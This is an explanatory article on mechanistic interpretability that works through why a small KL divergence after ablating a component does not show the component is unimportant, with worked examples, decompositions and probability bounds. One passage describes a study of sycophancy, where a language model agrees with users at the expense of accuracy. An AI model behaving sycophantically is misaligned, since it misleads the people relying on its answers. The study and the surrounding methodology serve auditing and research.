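# Does a small KL divergence show that a model component is unimportant?

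## The question and the measurements behind it

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network runs, often use ablation, which means they disable one component of the model and measure how much its predictions change. A component is any part they can disable separately, from a whole layer down to a piece of a weight matrix. One common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a single number for how much one probability distribution differs from another. When disabling a component produces a tiny KL divergence, researchers may quickly conclude that the component does not matter.

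*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) builds this inference into an algorithm called ACDC, which looks for a circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. ACDC works backwards from the model's output, overwriting one connection at a time with values from an altered input. If the KL divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection. The comment on that line of the algorithm reads "Edge is unimportant, remove permanently". The rule can work well. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should supply a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

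Whether a small KL divergence shows, in general, that a component is unimportant affects what engineers prune from a model, what researchers leave out of a circuit and what auditors never examine. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an agent to cut connections, with a reward based on keeping the KL divergence low. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, used a similar idea to split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into pieces. They trained the pieces so that, on any one input, the model can lose most of them in any combination with little change in its output. The pipeline in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) uses a language model to explain only the features that survive pruning, which saves money but leaves any feature pruned by mistake unexplained.

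### The model, the task and the ablation

GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, for a total of 144 heads and twelve MLP layers. At every position in the text, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. An attention head copies information from the vectors at other positions into the current one, while an MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately. Every component adds its output to the stream, and all later components read from it. Khadka explains that this is why so few components have about 32,000 connections between them.

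After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. These probabilities form the next-token distribution.

The running example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next token is "Mary". They named the task indirect object identification, or IOI. One simple way to solve it is to list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and traced most of the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention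 heads, including "name movers" that copy the remaining name to the output.

"Mary" and "John" are the answer tokens here, the tokens whose relative probabilities decide whether the model gets the task right. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 1.95 for "Mary", 0.69 for "the" and 0 for "John", the exponentials would be about 7, 2 and 1, giving probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Adding the same constant to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

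To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its output with something that carries less information about the input, such as zero, an average or the value from another sentence, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the method for attention heads to Michel and colleagues. In 2019 they removed the 144 heads of BERT, a Google language model, one at a time, recorded the drop in accuracy, and found that most heads contributed little. Citing that work, Huang (2026) cautions in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that a head engineers can prune without harming overall performance may still have been doing something specific to one task.

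### Scoring the change

Let p be the next-token distribution of the intact model and q that of the ablated model. The KL divergence from p to q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) × ln[ p(t) / q(t) ],

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that an ablation moves the three-token distribution as follows.

| Token | Intact model, p | Ablated model, q | p × ln(p/q) |
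|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.236 |
| the | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.081 |
| John | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.069 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.085 |

Single terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The value of 0.085 nats means that, for tokens sampled from the intact model, the ablated model's log-probability is lower than the intact model's by 0.085 on average, a typical loss of about 8% of their probability.

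The order of the two distributions affects the KL divergence. The same example gives 0.092 nats with the ablated model first. The difference between the two orders grows when an ablation reduces a token's probability from a meaningful value to nearly zero. If the probability of "John" fell from 0.10 to 0.0001, its term would be 0.69 nats with the intact model first and almost nothing in the reverse order.

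The intact model's distribution usually comes first in the KL divergence. Conmy and colleagues put it first, as does *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which measures the divergence at the last position of the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also measure from the run on the unaltered prompt. This order weights each token by the probability the intact model gave it, which makes sense because the intact model is the one under study. Tokens that the intact model considered unlikely therefore add little to the sum, even when they decide the task.

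Three other scores look only at the answer.

**Answer probability** is the probability of the right token. In the example it falls from 0.70 to 0.50.

**Logit difference** is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. It equals the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, because the softmax divides both exponentials by the same total, which cancels in the ratio. Before the ablation, "Mary" is seven times as likely as "John", a logit difference of 1.95. Afterwards, it is two and a half times as likely, a difference of 0.92. The logit difference falls by more than half, while the KL divergence is 0.085 nats.

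**Accuracy** is the share of prompts that the model gets right. In the example it does not change, because "Mary" remains the top token.

Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on 100,000 real IOI prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name scored higher 99.3% of the time, but its mean probability was only 49%. Roughly half of the probability was therefore on other tokens. KL divergence measures changes across all of these tokens, while logit difference compares only the two names.

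*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% on IOI, far below 99.3%. Both figures can be correct, because outranking "John" is easier than outranking the whole vocabulary, and the prompts may also differ. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the rule for counting an answer as correct. Accuracy can also miss the effect of an ablation when the score is near 0% or 100%. Huang tested GPT-2 small on addition, where it scored 0.0%, and on copying a word from a repeated sequence, where it scored 99.5%. No ablation can lower a score of zero, and near the top the model can lose much of its confidence without changing its first choice. Huang therefore ranked heads by the log-probability of the right answer.

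### Three meanings of "unimportant"

The claim that a component does not matter can mean at least three things:

- the output barely changes on the inputs that the researcher tried;
- the model still does the task;
- the component plays no part in the intact model's computation.

KL divergence measures the change in output directly. The other two claims need a further step, and none of the three guarantees the others.

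Removing a component can change a model's output without harming its performance on the task. Zhang and Nanda imagine an attention head that raises the logits of all names equally. Removing it would shift probability from names to other words and so raise the KL divergence, but the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" would not change. They regard such a head as outside the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, and favour logit difference because removing the head doesn't affect it.

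The pruned model that best predicts general text may also not be the one that performs best on a task. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared several methods for choosing which components to remove, and scored the pruned models on a task and on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The method with the lowest perplexity, 35.5 against 11.05 for the unpruned model, kept only 57% of the original task accuracy. Another method kept almost 99% with a perplexity of 156.2. Choosing the method by perplexity would therefore have lost much of the task accuracy, though this is a single comparison and perplexity is not KL divergence.

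A model can also succeed at the task without a component that it normally uses. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still did IOI well unless the missing layer was the first. When they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first together, it could no longer do the task. They also found "backup" heads that normally do not move the name to the output but start doing so once the usual name movers are gone. A name mover can therefore contribute to every ordinary run and still look dispensable when a researcher removes it.

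A study closer to safety work shows how much the meaning of "unimportant" matters. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They distinguished three supposed modes, driven by warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance, and found a corresponding direction or directions for each in the model's internal state. They then removed those directions and measured the resulting KL divergence on a scale where 0 matches removing random directions and 1 matches zeroing the whole layer. At layer 22, the scores were only 0.063, 0.008 and 0.012. Yet adding the directions to neutral runs recovered 86%, 98% and 40% of the shift in behaviour. The researchers concluded that the directions are not a necessary bottleneck and attributed the small KL values to redundancy. The injection results do not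 prove that the intact model relies on these directions, but an auditor who took the KL scores to mean "plays no part" would have dismissed directions that can produce the behaviour.

### Why researchers choose KL divergence

One practical advantage of KL divergence is that it needs no labels. A researcher must name a right answer and a wrong one to compute a logit difference, but KL divergence requires only the two distributions, so it works for any next-token prediction. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) used KL divergence as a proxy for performance when they ablated growing numbers of attention heads across several model families. They measured accuracy only in a separate test on mathematics problems.

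KL divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, so it can catch side effects nobody thought to look for, and it counts change in either direction. Direction matters because some components push the model away from the right answer. In the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues found "negative name movers", heads that lower the score of the name they attend to. Removing one raises the logit difference, which looks like an improvement, but it also raises the KL divergence because the output has moved away from the intact model's. Conmy and colleagues ran into this problem when an early version of ACDC maximised logit difference instead. The logit difference swung between 1.5 and 5.0 within one run, although the known IOI circuit has a value of 3.55, and which components the algorithm kept depended on the value at the time. They judged KL divergence the "least flawed" metric they had tried, though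 they noted that it did less well on one of their tasks, completing Python documentation.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, accept KL divergence as a metric for comparing full outputs, but they think it also tracks a lot of variation that the researcher may not care about. They advise computing several metrics, and they trust logit difference most when the results conflict.

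In an early study, *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two internal vectors are. They found that a few coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, dominated it. In two late layers of the model XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 contributed at least 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. To test whether the models' predictions depended on the same dimensions, they set each dimension to zero in turn in the last four layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, and averaged the resulting KL divergence over 10,000 predictions on Wikipedia text. They deliberately chose KL divergence over accuracy and perplexity because they wanted to know how much the predictions changed, regardless of the effect on task performance, and KL divergence is well suited to measuring that.

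In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity produced only "vanishingly small changes". This answers Timkey and van Schijndel's question, but it does not show that these "rogue" dimensions do nothing. Zeroing one often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary dimension did, so the effect was small mainly relative to the rogue dimension's very large share of cosine similarity. The rogue dimensions also responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text, and Timkey and van Schijndel suggest that they handle a small part of the models' linguistic abilities, such as punctuation and position. An average over Wikipedia text cannot show how much they matter for a task that depends on either of these.

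## Why a small KL divergence can hide the loss of a task

Because KL divergence gives little weight to tokens to which the intact model gave low probability, an ablation can remove the model's preference for the right answer while the KL divergence stays close to zero. The KL divergence in this case can be calculated exactly with a formula.

### Splitting the divergence at the answer tokens

Let A be the set of answer tokens, such as "Mary" and "John", and B the rest of the vocabulary. The answer mass, m, is the total probability that the intact model gives to A, and m′ is the same total in the ablated model. Dividing the intact model's answer probabilities by m gives p_A, its distribution over the answer tokens alone. Dividing the ablated model's answer probabilities by m′ gives q_A. The corresponding distributions over B are p_B and q_B.

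For an answer token t, p(t) = m × p_A(t) and q(t) = m′ × q_A(t), so the logarithm in the KL formula splits in two:

ln[ p(t) / q(t) ] = ln( m / m′ ) + ln[ p_A(t) / q_A(t) ].

Multiplying by p(t) and adding up over A gives m ln(m/m′) + m KL(p_A‖q_A). The tokens in B give the same expression with 1 − m and 1 − m′ in place of m and m′. Together they make

KL(p‖q) = kl(m, m′) + m × KL(p_A‖q_A) + (1 − m) × KL(p_B‖q_B),

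where kl(m, m′) = m ln(m/m′) + (1 − m) ln[(1 − m)/(1 − m′)] is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, with "is it an answer token?" as the question.

The kl term measures how much probability moves between the answer tokens and all other tokens. The term multiplied by m measures changes in how probability is divided among the answers, and the last term measures the same kind of change among the other tokens. No term can be negative, so they can't cancel. With two answer tokens, the logit difference depends only on how probability is divided between them, so any change in it contributes to the KL divergence only through the term multiplied by m.

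In the three-token example from the previous section, "Mary" and "John" together held 0.80 of the probability before the ablation and 0.70 after it. The kl term is 0.026 nats, the choice between the names contributes 0.80 × 0.074 = 0.059 nats, and "the" contributes nothing because it is alone in its group. The total is 0.085 nats, as calculated earlier. It includes most of the 0.074-nat change in the choice between the names because the names held most of the probability before the ablation.

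The formula is familiar from knowledge distillation, in which engineers train a small "student" model to match the output distribution of a larger "teacher". *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Cui et al., 2022) derives it for a single target class, and *ALRA* (Quang, Quang et al., 2026) gives it for any set of tokens. Both papers treat the weights as a defect for their purposes. When a teacher gives the target class a probability of 0.99, all the information about how it ranks the other classes gets a weight of 0.01.

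Zhao and colleagues tested whether that information was useful. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, and in one condition kept only the term for the other classes, at full weight. This gave higher accuracy than the ordinary KL loss in three of four teacher–student pairings. In one of those three, accuracy was 72.50% without a teacher, 73.63% with the ordinary loss and 74.26% with the single term. The gains are modest and come from training rather than ablation, but they show that the part of the distribution to which KL divergence gives little weight can contain useful information.

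### A lost preference that costs 0.0099 nats

Suppose two answer tokens together hold 2% of the probability, and the intact model splits that 2% 95 to 5 in favor of the right one. An ablation then makes the split even and changes nothing else.

| Token | Intact model | Ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Wrong answer | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| All other tokens | 0.980 | 0.980 |

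The logit difference falls from ln(19) = 2.94 to zero, so the ablated model has no preference left. Within the answer set, the KL divergence is

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.50) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.50) = 0.610 − 0.115 = 0.495 nats.

The answer mass and the probabilities of the other tokens are unchanged, so the full KL divergence is 0.02 × 0.495 = 0.0099 nats. With an answer mass of 0.9, the same loss of the task would give 0.445 nats, 45 times as much.

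A harmless change can produce the same KL divergence. If an ablation raised the probability of "the" from 50% to 57% and reduced every other token's probability in proportion, the KL divergence would also be 0.0099 nats, but the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers would not change. We therefore can't tell the two cases apart from the KL divergence alone. Standard inequalities limit how much probability can move at a given KL divergence, but both changes are well within those limits at 0.0099 nats.

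The loss of the task is comparatively hard to miss on IOI. On Wang and colleagues' averages, GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 49% and favors it over the other name by about 35 to 1, so the answer mass is near 0.5. Erasing the preference between the names would therefore produce a KL divergence of roughly 0.3 nats. A researcher used to KL divergences of that size could easily use a threshold that is far too high for a task with an answer mass of 0.02.

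Divergences around 0.01 nats are also common when a researcher disables something small. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) studied two further-trained versions of GPT-2 small, each with a set of learned features, and zeroed the 100 features that a gradient-based estimate ranked highest for a task, one at a time. On IOI, the mean KL divergence was between 0.005 and 0.011 nats, depending on the model and the training run that produced the features, and the median was about 0.001. Zeroing one of these top-ranked features therefore typically produced a KL divergence about a tenth of the one in the example.

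*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) reports that ablating single attention heads in five layers of GPT-2 small gave a KL divergence of at most 0.005 nats, about 24 times less than ablating an MLP layer at the same depth. It draws the usual conclusion that heads are "individually much less load-bearing than MLP blocks". This is fair as a statement about the overall output. But at a position where the answers together hold 1% of the probability, completely losing a 95-to-5 preference between them would also give a KL divergence of 0.005 nats.

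### Where low answer mass comes from

One cause is a prompt that does not force an answer. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) measured the total probability that six language models gave to the answer options of multiple-choice questions. One prompt format contained only the question, such as "kinetics change stored energy into", without the options. With this format, the options together received an average of 0.7% to 2.7% of the probability on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The most probable option was still correct 33% to 45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

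The extreme case was OPT 30B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The five options shared 0.05% of the probability, yet the model ranked the right one first on 53.2% of questions, compared with 20% for guessing. With so little probability on the options, losing a 95-to-5 preference completely would add only 0.00025 nats to the KL divergence. These figures are for whole answers, some of them several tokens long, so the probability on the first token alone may be higher. The models are also old.

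Researchers can raise the answer mass by rewriting the prompt, but that may change the behaviour they set out to study. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options with letters and asked OPT 30B to choose one, the answer mass on CommonsenseQA rose from 0.05% to 75%, but accuracy fell from 53.2% to 18.0%, slightly worse than guessing. In an ablation study on the new prompt, the KL divergence would reflect changes in the choice of answer, but the model would show no ability at the task for the study to locate.

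Another cause is that the model may write something else before the answer. After "gave a drink to", GPT-2 may reasonably continue with "the", and after "Answer:" a model may begin with a line break. Chat models often begin with a whole sentence. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I believe the answer is A", where the first token is "I" and the letter comes much later. The researchers started the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" so that the letter came next. First-token accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 72.1% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 62.1% to 63.9% for Ministral-8B, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

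High answer mass can also mislead if the tokens do not mean what the researcher assumes. Cappelletti and colleagues point out that "A" may be the first word of "A possible answer could be C". *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with the text that instruction-tuned models then wrote and found that the scores matched the text poorly, especially on sensitive topics where a model may refuse. In such cases, the logit difference between the letters is no more trustworthy than the KL divergence.

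Synonyms divide the probability further. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how strings such as "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even though they mean the same thing. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C", so about half of its probability was on tokens that begin the right answer. But the most likely single token was "Mos", at 0.312, which begins a wrong answer. A researcher who counted only "Saint" as correct would miss half of the probability on the right answer. An ablation that only moved probability from "Saint" to "St" would look like damage on that measure, and it would also raise the KL divergence.

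In longer replies, most positions carry no information about the answer. Yeom and colleagues collected 500 full-sentence replies from Qwen3.5-9B and tracked the probability of the right answer token by token. It was close to zero except at the step where the model names its answer. There, it averaged 0.92 in the correct replies. If an ablation removed a 95-to-5 preference at that step, the KL divergence there would be 0.46 nats. If the reply were 20 tokens long and the ablation affected nothing else, the average KL divergence would be only 0.023 nats per token.

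### Which distribution comes first

So far the answer mass has stayed the same. Suppose instead that an ablation cuts it a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 0.0002, keeps the split at 95 to 5, and spreads the lost probability over the other tokens in proportion. Only the kl term is then different from zero. With the intact model first, the "forward" order, it is

0.02 × ln(0.02/0.0002) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.9998) = 0.0921 − 0.0196 = 0.073 nats.

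With the ablated model first, the "reverse" order, it is

0.0002 × ln(0.0002/0.02) + 0.9998 × ln(0.9998/0.98) = −0.0009 + 0.0200 = 0.019 nats.

Forward KL averages over tokens drawn from the intact model. Of those tokens, 2% are answer tokens, and ablation makes each of them a hundred times less likely. Reverse KL averages over tokens drawn from the ablated model, which almost never produces an answer token. Nearly all the tokens in that average have become about 2% more likely, so losing the task raises reverse KL only slightly.

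| Answer mass falls from 0.02 to | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| 0.0002 | 0.073 | 0.019 |
| 0.00002 | 0.118 | 0.020 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.020 |

Each further tenfold cut in the answers' probability adds about 0.046 nats to the forward KL divergence. The reverse KL divergence cannot exceed −ln(0.98), or 0.0202 nats, even if that probability falls to zero.

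This asymmetry is well known to engineers who use KL divergence for distillation. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that the forward order penalises a student for giving low probability to any token the teacher considers likely, while the reverse order gives no weight to tokens the student never produces. *ToDi* (2025) analyses the asymmetry token by token and finds that forward KL gives the stronger signal when the student's probability for a token is too low, and reverse KL when it is too high.

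For ablation, forward KL is therefore better than reverse KL at detecting things the model can no longer do, but worse at detecting things it has started to do. If an ablation raises a token's probability from 0.0002 to 0.02, the two values swap, so forward KL is 0.019 nats and reverse KL is 0.073. The 95-to-5 example is mixed, because the probability of the right answer roughly halves while that of the wrong one rises tenfold. Its reverse KL is 0.0166 nats, higher than the forward 0.0099. Computing both is useful when looking for behaviour that a component normally suppresses.

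The hundredfold cut also leaves the logit difference unchanged at 2.94, although the probability of the right answer drops from 1.9% to 0.019%. *RELAY* (2026) describes a similar problem with its distillation loss, which compares teacher and student only within the teacher's top few tokens. This loss can be zero while the full KL divergence is not, because the teacher and student may give those tokens different total probabilities. A researcher who reports the answer mass next to the logit difference will catch this kind of damage.

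### What happens when the change is small

For small changes, the KL divergence has a simpler form that shows how much weight each token gets. Let δ(t) be the amount by which an ablation changes the logit of token t. By the definition of softmax, the new probability is

q(t) = p(t) × e^δ(t) / Z, where Z = Σ p(t) × e^δ(t).

Taking logarithms gives ln[p(t)/q(t)] = ln Z − δ(t). Averaging this over p gives the KL divergence exactly:

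KL(p‖q) = ln Z − mean of δ under p.

For small δ, the standard expansion of ln Z is the mean of δ plus half its variance, plus terms of higher order. The means cancel, leaving

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ × Var_p(δ) = ½ × δᵀ [ diag(p) − ppᵀ ] δ.

Here diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ contains the products of all pairs of probabilities. Their difference, diag(p) − ppᵀ, is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the KL divergence with respect to the logits. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses the same formula to estimate how strongly individual weights affect the output.

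If only one token's logit changes, by δ, and that token has probability π, the formula reduces to ½π(1 − π)δ². Raising the logit by 0.5 increases the KL divergence by about 0.031 nats for a token at 50% and by 0.000125 nats, 250 times less, for a token at 0.1%. Two improbable answers can therefore swap ranks without much effect on the total divergence.

In the 95-to-5 example, the logit of the right answer changes by ln(0.010/0.019) = −0.64, that of the wrong answer by ln(0.010/0.001) = +2.30, and the others not at all. The variance is

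0.019 × 0.64² + 0.001 × 2.30² − 0.0099² = 0.0130,

and half of it is 0.0065 nats. The exact value is 0.0099, so the approximation comes out about a third too low. The wrong answer is responsible: its change is too large for a formula that stops at the square. A rise of 2.30 multiplies the token's weight by ten, whereas 1 + δ + δ²/2 gives only about six. A researcher who relied on the approximation would see even less of the lost preference than the exact KL divergence reveals.

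The factor 1 − π can keep the KL divergence small even when the answer mass is 1. Suppose that two answer tokens hold all the probability and an ablation lowers their logit difference from 10 to 7. The KL divergence is about 0.0007 nats. The wrong answer's probability rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, so the model's behaviour on this prompt is practically the same. But the component may still have contributed three of the ten units of logit difference, and on a harder prompt with a smaller margin, those three could decide the answer.

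Because the formula depends on the square of the change, the KL divergences of separate ablations do not add up to the KL divergence of a joint one. For example, with an answer mass of 0.9, a 95-to-5 preference, and ten components that each supply a tenth of the logit difference, removing any one component gives a KL divergence of about 0.002 nats. Removing all ten gives 0.445 nats, more than 20 times the sum of the individual values, even if the components interact only through the final softmax. A search that tests components one at a time against a fixed KL threshold could therefore discard the whole group.

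### Why gradients return zero

Ablating components one at a time is slow because each measurement needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients. It scores each component by multiplying the change that the ablation would make to the component's output by the gradient of the chosen metric with respect to that output. The score is a linear estimate, starting from the intact model, of how much the ablation would change the metric.

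The derivative of KL(p‖q) with respect to the logit of token t in the ablated model is q(t) − p(t). At the intact model, q equals p, so the derivative is zero for every token and, by the chain rule, for every component. This makes a linear approximation of KL divergence flat at that point. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) explain in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that KL divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the intact model is at a minimum, where all gradients vanish. They therefore used task-specific metrics. Logit difference has a derivative of +1 with respect to the right answer's logit and −1 with respect to the wrong answer's, so it gives usable gradients whatever the probabilities are.

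Elimadi also notes that, for learned features, a linear estimate of the ablation KL is zero whatever the true effect, so he ran the actual ablations. Ranking heads by these gradients would give the most important head in the model the same score as an idle one, and any differences between their scores would be rounding error.

When the gradient of the KL divergence is zero, the second-order term can still give a useful estimate. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses this term to find which words in a prompt most affect the whole predicted distribution. Computing it would normally require the curvature of the entire network, which takes a lot of compute. Here, the network's curvature is multiplied by the zero gradient and drops out, leaving only the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ and the network's first derivatives. Keeping only the direction to which the output is most sensitive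 reduces the computation to a single backward pass. In tests that removed words from the prompt, this method and a related one outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) offers a second-order correction for attribution patching with any metric, which requires one extra computation involving the Hessian. For KL divergence the first-order part is zero, so the correction would supply the entire estimate. This estimate can distinguish an idle component from an active one. But because it is still weighted by diag(p) − ppᵀ, it is very small for a component that only chooses between two improbable tokens.

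Another way to avoid the flat point is to use integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps between the disabled and the intact state. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) does this for an adapter, a small set of weights added to a trained model, using the KL divergence between the model with the full adapter and the model with the adapter scaled down. The study's main result, a difference in similarity between sets of attributions, was 0.06 with one step, which is not clearly distinguishable from zero. It was 0.31 with four steps and 0.26 with the seven steps used in the main analysis.

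## What a small KL divergence does rule out

A small KL divergence limits how far any probability can have moved. The limit covers every token and every set of tokens, including those nobody checked, and this is enough for some purposes. But a limit of a few percentage points constrains little when an answer had a probability of only 2% to begin with.

### How far a probability can move

Let S be any set of tokens, such as all the correct answers or all the swear words, and let p(S) and q(S) be its total probability in the intact and the ablated model. Putting S in the place of the answer tokens in the previous section's formula splits the KL divergence into three terms, none of them negative. Dropping two of them leaves

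kl(p(S), q(S)) ≤ KL(p‖q).

This is a data-processing bound, because sorting the tokens into two groups discards information and so cannot increase the divergence. The resulting limits on q(S) have no closed-form formula, but a computer can find them by binary search, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains.

Pinsker's inequality is a simpler and slightly weaker version. The divergence between two yes-or-no distributions can be written as an integral,

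kl(a, b) = ∫ (a − t) / [t(1 − t)] dt, from t = b to t = a.

Since t(1 − t) is never more than ¼, the integral is at least 2(a − b)². Combining this with the data-processing bound gives

|p(S) − q(S)| ≤ √(KL/2).

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tokens. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to √(KL/2), so with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the probability of any set of tokens can change by at most 7.1 percentage points.

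| Probability in the intact model | Range allowed by Pinsker at 0.01 nats | Range allowed by the data-processing bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.97 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 0.02 | 0 to 0.09 | 0.006 to 0.047 |
| 0 | 0 to 0.07 | 0 to 0.01 |

The two bounds agree near 0.50, where t(1 − t) is about ¼, and differ most near 0 and 1. An answer that the intact model gave 90% of the time still appears at least 85% of the time. If the intact model gave an answer 2% of the time, Pinsker's inequality allows its probability to fall to zero. The sharper bound keeps it above 0.6%, but the answer can still lose up to 70% of its original probability.

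The last row matters to an auditor who worries about new behaviour. If the intact model never produced a certain token, an ablation with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats can raise that token's probability to at most 1%, which rules out a frequent new output but not a rare one.

These ranges assume that the intact model comes first in the KL divergence. In the reverse order, an answer's probability could fall from just below 1% to zero at a divergence of 0.01 nats.

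Researchers usually report an average KL divergence over many prompts. The 7-point limit then applies to the average change in probability, because the average of the square roots cannot exceed the square root of the average. If a benchmark scores one sampled token per question, an average of 0.01 nats on those questions means that expected accuracy changes by at most 7 points, though the probability of a correct answer to a single question can change by much more.

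### The KL/m rule

A task often depends on how the model divides probability among the answer tokens, and a limit on this follows from the same formula. The term for the choice among the answers is m × KL(p_A‖q_A), where m is the answer mass. It cannot exceed the whole, so

KL(p_A‖q_A) ≤ KL(p‖q) / m.

*Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (2026) states the underlying identity, the chain rule, for any split of the outcomes into two groups. Applying Pinsker's inequality within the answer set shows that no answer's share of the answer mass can change by more than √(KL/2m). To keep the change within e, it is enough to have

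KL(p‖q) ≤ 2me².

For a limit of 5 percentage points (e = 0.05), this gives 0.0045 nats at an answer mass of 0.9 and 0.0001 nats at an answer mass of 0.02.

Dividing by the probability of a subset is a standard step in information theory. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) uses it to bound how much a weak signal can raise the success rate among the cases it selects. If the signal selects only a small fraction of cases, all of its information may be concentrated in them, just as a small KL divergence may come entirely from a few answer tokens.

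In the example from the previous section, losing a 95-to-5 preference at an answer mass of 0.02 produced a KL divergence of 0.0099 nats. For that divergence, the rule limits the change in the right answer's share to √(0.0099/0.04), or about 50 points, which is close to the actual change of 45 points. At an answer mass of 0.9, the same divergence would limit the change to about 7 points.

A KL divergence above the limit proves nothing about the task, however, because harmless changes elsewhere in the vocabulary also raise it.

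Each prompt's KL divergence has to be divided by that prompt's answer mass, m, before any averaging over prompts. Suppose that two prompts have answer masses of 0.9 and 0.02 and that each shows a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. Dividing by the average answer mass, 0.46, gives a limit of about 10 points on how far the shares have moved, but the correct limit for the second prompt is 50 points.

### Scores that KL divergence limits, and one that it does not

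At 0.01 nats, the guarantees for common scores are as follows.

| Score | Guarantee at 0.01 nats |
|---|---|
| Probability of an answer or set of answers | Changes by at most 7 points |
| Right answer's share of the answer mass | Changes by at most 7.5 points if m = 0.9, or 50 points if m = 0.02 |
| Most probable token | Stays the same if its lead was more than 14 points |
| Logit difference | No general limit |

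The third row concerns greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token. Suppose the top token has probability a and the runner-up b. Removing the top token's lead takes the least KL divergence when both tokens end up with probability (a + b)/2 and all other probabilities stay the same. This minimum is at least (a − b)²/[2(a + b)] nats. If the top two tokens have probabilities 0.70 and 0.20, the minimum is 0.147 nats, so a KL divergence of 0.01 nats is too small to change the model's choice.

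In a near-tie, however, the model's output can change when the probabilities barely move. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.39, swapping them changes the greedy output but gives a KL divergence of only 0.00025 nats. Here the KL divergence accurately reflects how little the probabilities changed, while greedy accuracy exaggerates the change. A researcher who sees greedy accuracy fall at a tiny KL divergence should check how many of the prompts the model now gets wrong were near-ties before concluding that the component matters.

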